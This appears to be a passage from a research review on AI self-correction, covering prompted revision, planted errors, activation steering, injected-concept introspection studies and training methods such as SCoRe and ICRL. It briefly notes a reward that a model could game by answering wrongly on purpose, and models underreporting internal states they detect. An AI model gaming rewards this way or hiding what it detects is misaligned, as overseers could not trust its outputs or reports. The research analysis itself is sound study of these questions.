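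On harder questions without such a check, review spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. On the multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 35.0% before review and 34.5% after. It fixed 12.75% of all its answers and spoiled 13.25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. It fixed 11.0% of all its answers and spoiled 8.5%, or about three quarters of those it first had right, which looks more like choosing again than finding errors.

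The gains varied by task. Two language models rated each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The gains correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Scores rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on movie recommendations.

Some of these gains may come from extra reasoning rather than criticism. For the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt told it to start with its reasoning and then give the answer. The study did not compare revision with another independent attempt using the same amount of compute.

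Zhang tested 29 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It fixed 381 answers and spoiled 44, or 19.1% of those that had been right. But the starting score is strangely low, since Tie and colleagues recorded 81.6% for the same model on a sample of GSM8K problems. Most of the repaired answers were therefore probably wrong because of how the experiment obtained them, not because the model made mathematical errors. Zhang warns that answer formats and length limits affect the measured changes, and could verify the detailed records behind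 only two of the 82 results.

One of those two shows how far an instruction can determine the outcome. A prompt told OLMo-3-7B to act as a verifier and keep its earlier answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. The model had answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly before the review. The review made none of those answers wrong, but it also corrected none of the other 786. Prompts that pushed models to change their answers made results worse. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. Those that urged a change most strongly did more harm than a neutral request to double-check.

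Zhang also trained a small predictor to decide whether to ask for a revision, using only signs from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the format was right. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% with all its revisions, and 86.0% when the predictor chose which answers to revise. In that case, the first answer contained useful information about when to revise that the model had not used in its own review. The result is tentative because Zhang could not confirm that the predictor's training and test questions were separate in every case. In other cases, the predictor blocked most of the useful corrections.

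### Reasoning models

Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from further correction, and they attribute this to the checking these models already do before they answer. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose scores barely changed after review. They count it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on patterns of verification and reflection from DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model they studied, improved considerably on most tests, but it had started with very low scores on several of them.

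Gemini Pro was the strongest model in the experiments by Stav and colleagues, who used version 3 for some tests and 2.5 for others. After review, its accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on Boolean satisfiability and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On Humanity's Last Exam, it corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. This means it lost about 27% of its initially right answers, even though it had reasoned before giving them.

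Zhang's 29 models include eight that are either Phi reasoning models from Microsoft or smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Revision lowered the accuracy of all eight on BoolQ, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point. On GSM8K it raised the accuracy of seven. The eighth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had answered 1,220 of 1,319 problems correctly before revision. It then corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and changed 31 of its right answers to wrong ones (2.5%). Its total fell by four because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

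Some of the gains on GSM8K could come from the model finishing work that its first attempt left incomplete. Zhang checked this in the Phi-4-reasoning-plus experiment and found that 650 of the first reasoning traces reached the length limit before the model had finished. Zhang also did not test the leading commercial models, so the newest reasoning systems may behave differently.

If prompted review improves a model's accuracy only slightly, that is weak evidence that the model had already criticized its own work. Any model with high initial accuracy, however it got there, has few errors to fix and many correct answers that review could make wrong. Reasoning models may well check their work internally, but researchers have to establish that from what the models do before they answer.

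### Review in a fresh session

Models may review their own work poorly because they can still see the conversation in which they produced it. Earlier instructions and arguments might lead them to defend their choices. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related "blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same text comes from a user. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new session helps by comparing reviews done there with reviews done in the original session.

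Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 pieces of work in Korean: 10 programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. For example, one error made the program that counted business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. In the first, it reviewed the work in the original session. In the second, it reviewed the work again in that session, with the first review visible. In the third, it reviewed the work in a new session, with the original request included. In the fourth, which Song calls Cross-Context Review, it reviewed the work in a new session that contained only the work.

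Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that match planted errors with the share of planted errors that the review finds. A perfect review would score 100%. Cross-Context Review scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, the new session with the original request 23.8%, and the second review in the original session 21.7%. Reviews in the best condition found about 1.4 of the five errors in each piece.

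The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. In the revised version, Song excluded one run of the single-review condition because its records might not have been unedited model output. All three advantages are significant only if that run is included.

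The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation history, because reviews in the original session were in Korean and reviews in new sessions were in English. English might help the model reason, but the scoring program compared the reported problems with Korean descriptions of the errors, which might have put English reviews at a disadvantage. The planted errors also differ from mistakes a model makes while trying to be right, since the model's original reasoning may never have supported them.

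The experiment gives some reason to start a new session for a second review. It doesn't show that models are generally better critics of work they no longer recognize as their own. It also doesn't show how much a separate reviewer can gain from new evidence, such as what the Anthropic evaluator saw when it clicked through a running application.

### What a prompt adds

A successful prompted review shows that a model can recognize and repair some of its errors. An internal critic would need this ability, because a model can't act on errors it can't recognize. The results on Boolean satisfiability show this ability for one kind of problem.

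The prompt, however, starts the review and selects the text for the model to examine. It may also supply a method, such as checking each clause, or imply that there is an error to find. An internal critic would have to start evaluating without any of this. Prompted review can therefore show that a model can recognize a mistake, but not that it would have checked for one without the prompt.

When a prompted review fails to improve accuracy, the result is just as hard to interpret. Suppose one model checks its work as it writes and reaches 90% accuracy. It has already fixed every error it can recognize, so a prompted review adds nothing. A second model doesn't check its first answer, which leaves errors for a prompted review to fix, and the review raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. A third model never checks and can't recognize any of its errors, so it gains nothing from review, like the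 first. We can't distinguish the first and third models by their accuracy before and after a prompted review, because they differ in what happened before the first answer was complete.

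## Experiments that disturb a model in mid-answer

Researchers study whether a model checks its work before finishing a first answer by letting it start the answer, changing something, and letting it continue without telling it about the change. If the model recovers, it does so without being told to review its work. The researchers also know exactly what went wrong and when, which they rarely do with a model's natural mistakes.

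Experimenters can disturb a model in mid-answer by changing either the text or the activations. The model can read an error planted in the text. Changing the activations leaves no visible error at first, although the model may soon write things it otherwise wouldn't have. The weakness of both methods is that the error comes from the experimenter, so a model might catch a mistake it would never have made and still miss the ones it does make.

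### Errors planted in the text

A chat model reads a conversation in which hidden labels mark each passage as the user's or the model's. In a technique called prefilling, software fills in the first part of the model's answer, and the model continues as if it had written those words. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used prefilling to present the same error to a model either as the user's or as the model's own.

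In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. When the planted answer stood in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without comment. When the same words stood in the user's message, the model replied that 3 was incorrect and gave the answer as 2. Tsui calls this difference the *blind spot* and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's answer) / P(correct | error in the user's message),

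where each P is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in user messages and from 20 of the same errors in its own answers, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. If it never recovers from the user's errors, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero, because the model has shown no ability that it could be failing to use.

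The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school math solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted an error, and 448 solutions with real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, and was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models could often recognize the error, since they corrected it for a user, but they failed to correct it in what looked like their own work.

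However, the comparison changes both the apparent author of the error and whether the model has to write more. A model that reads the error in a user's message has to begin a new reply, while a model that has just "given" the wrong answer can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The effect was very large in Qwen3-32B. Without its reasoning mode, the model recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own answers, but from 79.3% when "Wait" followed them. With its reasoning mode on and no added word, it recovered from 89.4%. Much of the difference in these models therefore lies in whether they start a check, not whether they could carry one out.

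But the experimenter supplied the "Wait", and only where there was an error. An internal critic would have to detect the error and supply the "Wait" itself. The test also doesn't measure how many correct answers "Wait" would make wrong.

### A direction for whose words they are

Tsui then looked for the blind spot in the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each planted error, Tsui recorded the activations at the error's last token, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's turn, and subtracted the second from the first. The average of these differences is a direction that represents whose turn the error appeared in.

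If the models' failure to correct themselves depends on this direction, moving the activations along it should change their behavior. Tsui subtracted the direction at one layer while a model processed an error in its own answer, which made its activations more like those for an error in a user's message. Larger changes led the models to correct more errors, up to a point. A random direction of the same size generally had little effect. The direction came from the grade-school problems but also worked on the other two sets, so it isn't specific to one kind of question.

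The word "Wait" hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it must trigger correction in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learned from ordinary text that a reconsideration tends to follow such words. These networks may have no single mechanism that triggers self-correction.

### The model's own mistakes

Most of the planted errors were not the model's own, and this affects how often models catch them. Tsui also collected math and factual errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, so by definition the models had caught none of these in their own answers. When Tsui presented the same errors as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

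If a model fails to correct 100 of its own errors, it catches roughly 4 to 11 of them when they are attributed to a user. For the rest, the model may lack the knowledge to see the error, or the new label may fail to trigger a check. Tsui therefore treats the figure as a lower limit on how many of these errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Even so, it suggests that the 64.5% blind spot is weak evidence of how many natural errors a model could fix by checking, since the model already found those errors plausible enough to write.

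Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on R1's reasoning traces, recovered from 91.6% of the errors planted in its own answers to grade-school problems and 88.9% of those planted in user messages. Tsui attributes the difference to training data that contains many corrections. Further training on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's blind spot by 76%.

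### A more favorable result

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports robust self-correction in models with and without reasoning training, which seems to contradict Tsui. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, made one change to it, such as moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model then continued from the altered text, and the researchers checked whether it still reached the right answer. They also had every model continue from another model's altered text.

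In one problem, overtime pay was 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the calculation with 1.5. Then, without being asked to check, it wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and calculated the right amount.

These are the shares of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

| Model | No error planted | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
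| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

"Robust" describes R1 well but the other models much less well. After a single planted error, the three smallest models failed on nearly nine problems in ten, and the two 70-billion-class models without reasoning training failed on more than half. The two studies therefore differ more in emphasis than in results. Both find that ordinary models can correct themselves without a prompt but usually don't, and that R1 and models trained on its output usually do.

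Some of the recoveries may also have been easy. A model can catch the wrong overtime rate just by comparing its text with the problem statement a few lines above. Silver and colleagues warn that their changes may be easier to detect than natural errors, and suggest planting wrong continuations that the model considers likely. Such tests would reveal more about the model's own mistakes.

QwQ was unusual in recovering from 66.4% of errors in its own text but only 24.0% in another model's. If models were simply better at spotting others' errors, the reverse would be expected. Silver and colleagues examined QwQ's answers and found that whether it began checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing. It often went back over its steps when the text was in its usual exploratory style, but often continued without checking after a conventional solution. Its checking was unprompted but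 partly a habit of style, and a critic that works in only one style of writing would be unreliable.

### A mathematical account that does not hold up

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a theory of why the blind spot exists. The theory treats an error as a small disturbance in the activations that can grow or fade as the model writes. A matrix F describes how a disturbance at the start changes by the end, and its *spectral radius* ρ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying F repeatedly would make disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and could make them grow if ρ is above 1. The theory's main claim is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

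A second claim concerns words such as "Wait". Let κ measure how strongly the word changes the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word is supposed to trigger correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Petrova and Vejsiu put κ for "Wait" at about 0.243, well above the threshold of about 0.026 at ρ = 0.95, and present this as an explanation of Tsui's 89.3%. But by their own first claim, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. The text models in which they report a large blind spot have ρ between 1.08 and 1.42. In that range the threshold is negative, so any word would pass, and they themselves call the threshold vacuous there.

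The proof of the main claim also doesn't match Tsui's experiment. It treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's own error as a disturbance in the activations, and it derives the blind spot from this difference. In the experiment, both errors are text that the experimenter inserted, and both enter the network in the same way.

The reported measurements are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give 64.5% as the blind spot across four models before any intervention, the same figure as Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. Elsewhere they list the four models' blind spots as 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Whether errors grow or fade inside a network is a reasonable question, but this account gives no good reason to think the answer explains the blind spot.

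### Pushing the activations off topic

Researchers can also disturb the network directly, without changing the text. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. For example, adding a direction associated with cooking makes the model more likely to write about food, whatever the user asked.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models while the models answered 38 requests for explanations. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into a large number of features, or *latents*, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. For each answer, they chose a latent unrelated to the request and boosted it at every token. They adjusted the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, since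 weak steering has little effect and strong steering produces gibberish.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a latent for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although it brought in a law from optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

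Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the final attempt scored higher than the first. In the four smaller models, the rate of successful recovery was below 1%. The models never restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the restarts were not just a verbal habit. The count misses answers that returned to the topic without the model announcing a restart. The study included only one large model, so its higher rate might reflect its training rather than its size.

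To look for a cause, the researchers searched for latents that respond to a mismatch between question and answer. They paired the same answers with the right and wrong questions, compared the model's activations, and found 26 latents that differed. When they set these latents to zero during steering (*ablation*), the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating similar latents chosen at random didn't reduce recovery, and ablating the 26 also reduced it on a new set of questions.

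This meets part of the definition of an internal critic, because something in the activations that distinguishes relevant from irrelevant answers affects whether the model restarts. However, three quarters of the restarts remained. About half of the 26 latents were more active when the answer was off topic and about half when it was on topic, and some appear to represent the structure of a conversation or the wording of a correction. McKenzie and colleagues say they have not isolated a monitoring circuit.

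### What triggers the restart

The model may have written "Wait" because it detected the disturbance in its activations, or because the text of its last few sentences was off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by prefilling the off-topic openings of steered answers into the same model with steering switched off, which kept the off-topic text but removed the disturbance.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder restarts.

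That rules out the interpretation that the model detects someone tampering with it, but it doesn't rule out self-critique. A model that reads its own paragraph, judges it irrelevant and starts again without being told to has evaluated its work and acted on the result. However, even without steering, the model carried on from an obviously irrelevant opening at least 86% of the time.

After a restart, the steering still pushes the model off topic, so how the model stays on topic also needs explaining. Part of the explanation could be that it now has relevant text to continue from. To measure this, the researchers scored steered continuations from 447 recovery episodes. Continuations scored 8.7 with no relevant text before them and 30.4 after relevant text written without steering. The text that followed the model's natural corrections scored 54.5.

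Relevant text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from the model's specific wording, from internal mechanisms that the correction triggers, or from both. Selection might also explain part of it. If the 447 episodes were all successful recoveries as the study defines them, the researchers had already selected cases in which the model went on to do well, while the other two scores come from new, unfiltered continuations.

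### More attempts but no more success

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether training could produce this kind of recovery. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses containing an off-topic start, an admission of the mistake and a proper answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these and normal responses, scoring it only on the correction so that it wouldn't learn to wander off topic. As the share of correction examples increased, the steered model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

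The likely reason is that the model trained on examples of recovery while nothing was disturbing its activations. It could learn to follow irrelevant text with an apology and a relevant answer, and without steering that answer was easy to write. In the test, the steering stayed on after the apology and pulled the second attempt off topic as it had the first. The prefilling experiment fits this explanation, since the larger model's restarts succeeded about 95% of the time once the steering was off.

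McKenzie and colleagues also consider whether constant steering limits how good any second attempt can be. They tried only one training method on one small model, and training with the steering on might give a different result.

An instruction to stop and get back on track if the answer went off topic had a similar effect. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. It seems to be much easier to make a model criticize itself more often than to make it do so well.

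### Injected concepts

Steered models usually write off-topic text before they restart, so it's hard to tell whether they detect the disturbance itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to settle this by asking the model directly, before it had written anything revealing. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

To find a direction that represents a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a user asked it to tell them about that word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Experiments of this kind usually disturb a model without telling it.

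A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection and named the right concept, with the report coming before any mention of the concept. The order matters because a model that first writes "bread" for no reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models that Lindsey tested reported one.

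To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The models did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect an injection because this gave it a chance to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

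But the ability nearly disappeared without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. An internal critic has to work without being told what to look for.

### What the replications found

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the most favorable layers, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

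When Qwen named a wrong concept, its guess was "apple" about three quarters of the time, and wrong guesses had no evident connection to the injected concept. Correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, correct guesses became much rarer at many layers, but detection hardly changed. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. When the models do name the concept, it may be because the injection has been pushing them to talk about it.

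Their controls give some reason to doubt even the detection. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At one of the better layers, with strong steering, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these at the same layer, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions may well explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

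*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, traces Gemma3-27B's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features. By default, "gate" features push the model to answer no. "Evidence" features earlier in the network respond to many kinds of injection and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer yes. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

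The same study found when in training the ability appears. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, first distinguished the two cases after Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training only on good answers did not produce the ability. Nothing in the preference data was about injections, and the researchers could remove any one subject from it without losing the effect. This example is encouraging for the idea that a critic can form inside a network, because a mechanism that monitors one property of the network's own state developed as a by-product of training for something else.

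The models may also detect more than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and this seems to keep them from reporting some of what they detect.

### Detecting an injection or detecting oddity

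Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's experiment compares only normal trials and injected ones. In those trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in the same cases, so correct answers can't show which the model detects. They added trials without injection in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

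Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also frequently reported these strange prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated network, and neither. Llama scored near chance and chose the manipulated network too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish an odd prompt from a change to its activations. The researchers did not have access to the original study's Claude models, which might do better.

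Their other objection would apply even to a model that passed this test. A simple program could measure the overall size of a network's activations and print "my activations were altered" whenever that size exceeded a limit. The program might be right every time without representing anything about what the activations mean. Similarly, a model uses its activations to classify a review as positive, and nobody would call that introspection. Lindsey, too, requires that the model represent its state *as* its own, and acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

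In a related group of studies, models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words could predict these labels about as well as the models did. The models may have been classifying the sentences they read, without using any access to their own activations.

Other researchers have tested whether a model can detect an injection after it has ended. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether its previous message had contained an injected thought. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the team found that the model's stored activations still contained information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this doesn't establish that the model recognizes the concept as injected, since the leftover activations could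 just make some words more likely. The debate is far from over, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that introspection is hard even to define.

### Why noticing a concept is not judging one's work

Of these experiments, one of Lindsey's comes closest to self-evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally replied that it was an accident. Lindsey repeated the trial and injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the prefilled word. The model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the word had appeared, did not have this effect.

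So the model draws on a record in its earlier activations of what it was about to say, as well as rereading the conversation to judge whether "bread" is a sensible reply. It compares an output with an internal state, which could be useful to a critic. For instance, a check of this kind could catch an unlikely token that the software around the model happened to sample.

But the check tests whether the model intended the word, not whether the word is right. Like a critic that only restates the actor's probabilities, it can't detect an error in a word the model intended, and most errors that come from false beliefs or faulty reasoning are of that kind.

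Detecting an injected concept has the same limitation. An injection makes the activations unusual for their context, and the mechanism that Macar and colleagues found responds to that. A wrong step in a proof may involve nothing unusual, because a network can make mistakes while working normally. An unusual state can also be harmless or even helpful, as when a model thinks of an unexpected but correct approach. To judge its work, a model needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse, and it would often be wrong if it relied on how unusual its activations were.

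## Experiments that train models to check themselves

Reasoning models recovered from planted errors far more often than ordinary chat models did, which suggests that training accounts for much of the difference. Developers can deliberately train a model to review its work by rewarding good revisions. A habit of checking might also develop when training rewards only the final answer, if checking helps the model get more answers right. A model that has learned to revise when told to may never do so unprompted, so success with one kind of training doesn't show that the other works.

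### Rewarding a better second attempt

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a method called RISE to train models to improve an answer over several turns. After the model answers a math problem, the researchers send it a fixed message that the answer is wrong and it should try again. They get a better answer for the next turn either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 new attempts by the model itself. They then train the model to give the better answer after its own earlier attempt, and can repeat the process with the newly trained model. The model's own attempts are more useful for this training than another model's, which may contain different mistakes.

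Llama2-7B, trained with a stronger model as teacher, scored 37.3% on GSM8K at its first attempt and 55.0% after five turns of revision, by majority vote over the five answers. A vote over five independent first attempts scored 51.0%, about four points lower. Llama-3-8B learned only from its own best attempts. Its score rose from 65.6% to 73.8% over five turns, but five independent attempts scored higher, at 80.7%.

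RISE hardly tests whether a model can judge its own work. The model receives a message that its answer is wrong even when it is right, so it never has to decide whether the answer is correct. The vote limits the harm when the model abandons a right answer. When the researchers had the trained Llama2 model criticize and revise its answers, as in Self-Refine, its score fell from 37.3% to 33.3%.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, let the model decide whether its solution needed correcting. They told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition math fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected 4.6% of all its answers and changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

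Training the model to imitate successful corrections didn't solve the problem. One version, trained on examples in which a wrong answer became right, turned even more right answers into wrong ones (19.6%). Another version, whose examples also included right answers that stayed right, stopped changing whether any answer was right. Another problem was that the examples came from the model before this training. As training went on, the model got better at fixing those old answers but worse at fixing its new ones.

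With reinforcement learning, a model practices on the mistakes it currently makes. But if training rewards only a correct second answer, the model can earn the reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. On the training problems, this works as well as learning to correct mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way, its first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer.

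Their method, SCoRe, makes this shortcut less attractive in two stages. During the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to revise them well to earn more. During the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(r_2 − r_1),

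where r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, spoiling a right one costs 2, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. A model could in principle get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose the first time. The model doesn't seem to have learned this, because its first answers also improved.

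After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Its reviews improved mostly because it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of answers it spoiled this way fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although it also had fewer wrong answers to correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro did learn to correct more. It fixed 15.2% of its programs, up from 7.9% before training, and spoiled 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

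Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus cut the gain on math roughly in half. A model trained to answer only once, with a reward for right answers, had the highest first score, 61.8%. It lost 2.4 points when asked to review its work, so in that experiment the reward did not produce a useful critic.

SCoRe shows that a model can learn when to leave an answer alone. The critic is still imposed, because the model reviews its answer in response to a prompt. Training also covered only one round of revision.

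### Taking the critic away

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps the benefit of criticism after the critic is removed. A single network plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. When the solver fails a task, the critic reads the attempt and writes a critique, and the solver tries again with the critique in its prompt. The critic earns its full reward when the next attempt succeeds, so it learns to write critiques that help this solver.

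A successful second attempt may depend heavily on the critique, which the solver won't have later. Lin and colleagues therefore delete the critique from the training example and give each token of the corrected attempt a weight:

w = P(token | task) / P(token | task, critique).

If the critique raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the token's weight is 0.5. If it raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the weight is 0.02, and the solver learns almost nothing from that token. The solver therefore learns mainly from the parts of the correction that it might have written without the critique.

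The model kept its gain when it worked without the critic. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.3% on five sets of math problems, compared with 55.0% before training and 68.3% after ordinary GRPO. In AlfWorld, the text game about household chores, it completed 90.5% of tasks, compared with 82.5% after GRPO. Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also trains on critiques, did nearly as well on math, with 73.3%, and equally well on AlfWorld.

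When the researchers added the critic back, success in AlfWorld rose to 95.0%. A separate critic four times the size raised it to 94.5%, but its critiques averaged 527 tokens, compared with 57 for the trained critic. Training had therefore made the critic efficient, at least for its own solver. An earlier system, GLoRE, used separately trained networks to find and repair errors. Qu and colleagues report that it gained at most 3.4 points on GSM8K without access to the correct answers.

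ICRL's results are good evidence that training with criticism improves a solver, but weak evidence of an internal critic. The solver trains on the task and the corrected attempt, without the failed attempt or the critique, so it mostly learns to do the task right the first time. The corrected attempt might include some checking, but we can't tell from final success rates whether the solver improved by checking its work or by making better first choices.

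The critic works only on attempts that the environment has already marked as failures, so it learns to diagnose failures without having to detect them.

### R1-Zero and its "aha moment"

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model learning to check its own work without anyone setting out to train it to. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's habit of stopping to recheck its work as an "aha moment." To track this habit, three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait," "mistake" and "verify." The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

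The surge may be partly due to a change in the training setup. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which gave the model more room to reconsider, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The list also includes "but" and "however," which are common in any long argument. Answers grew much longer over training, so a raw count would have risen even if such words had become no more frequent per page.

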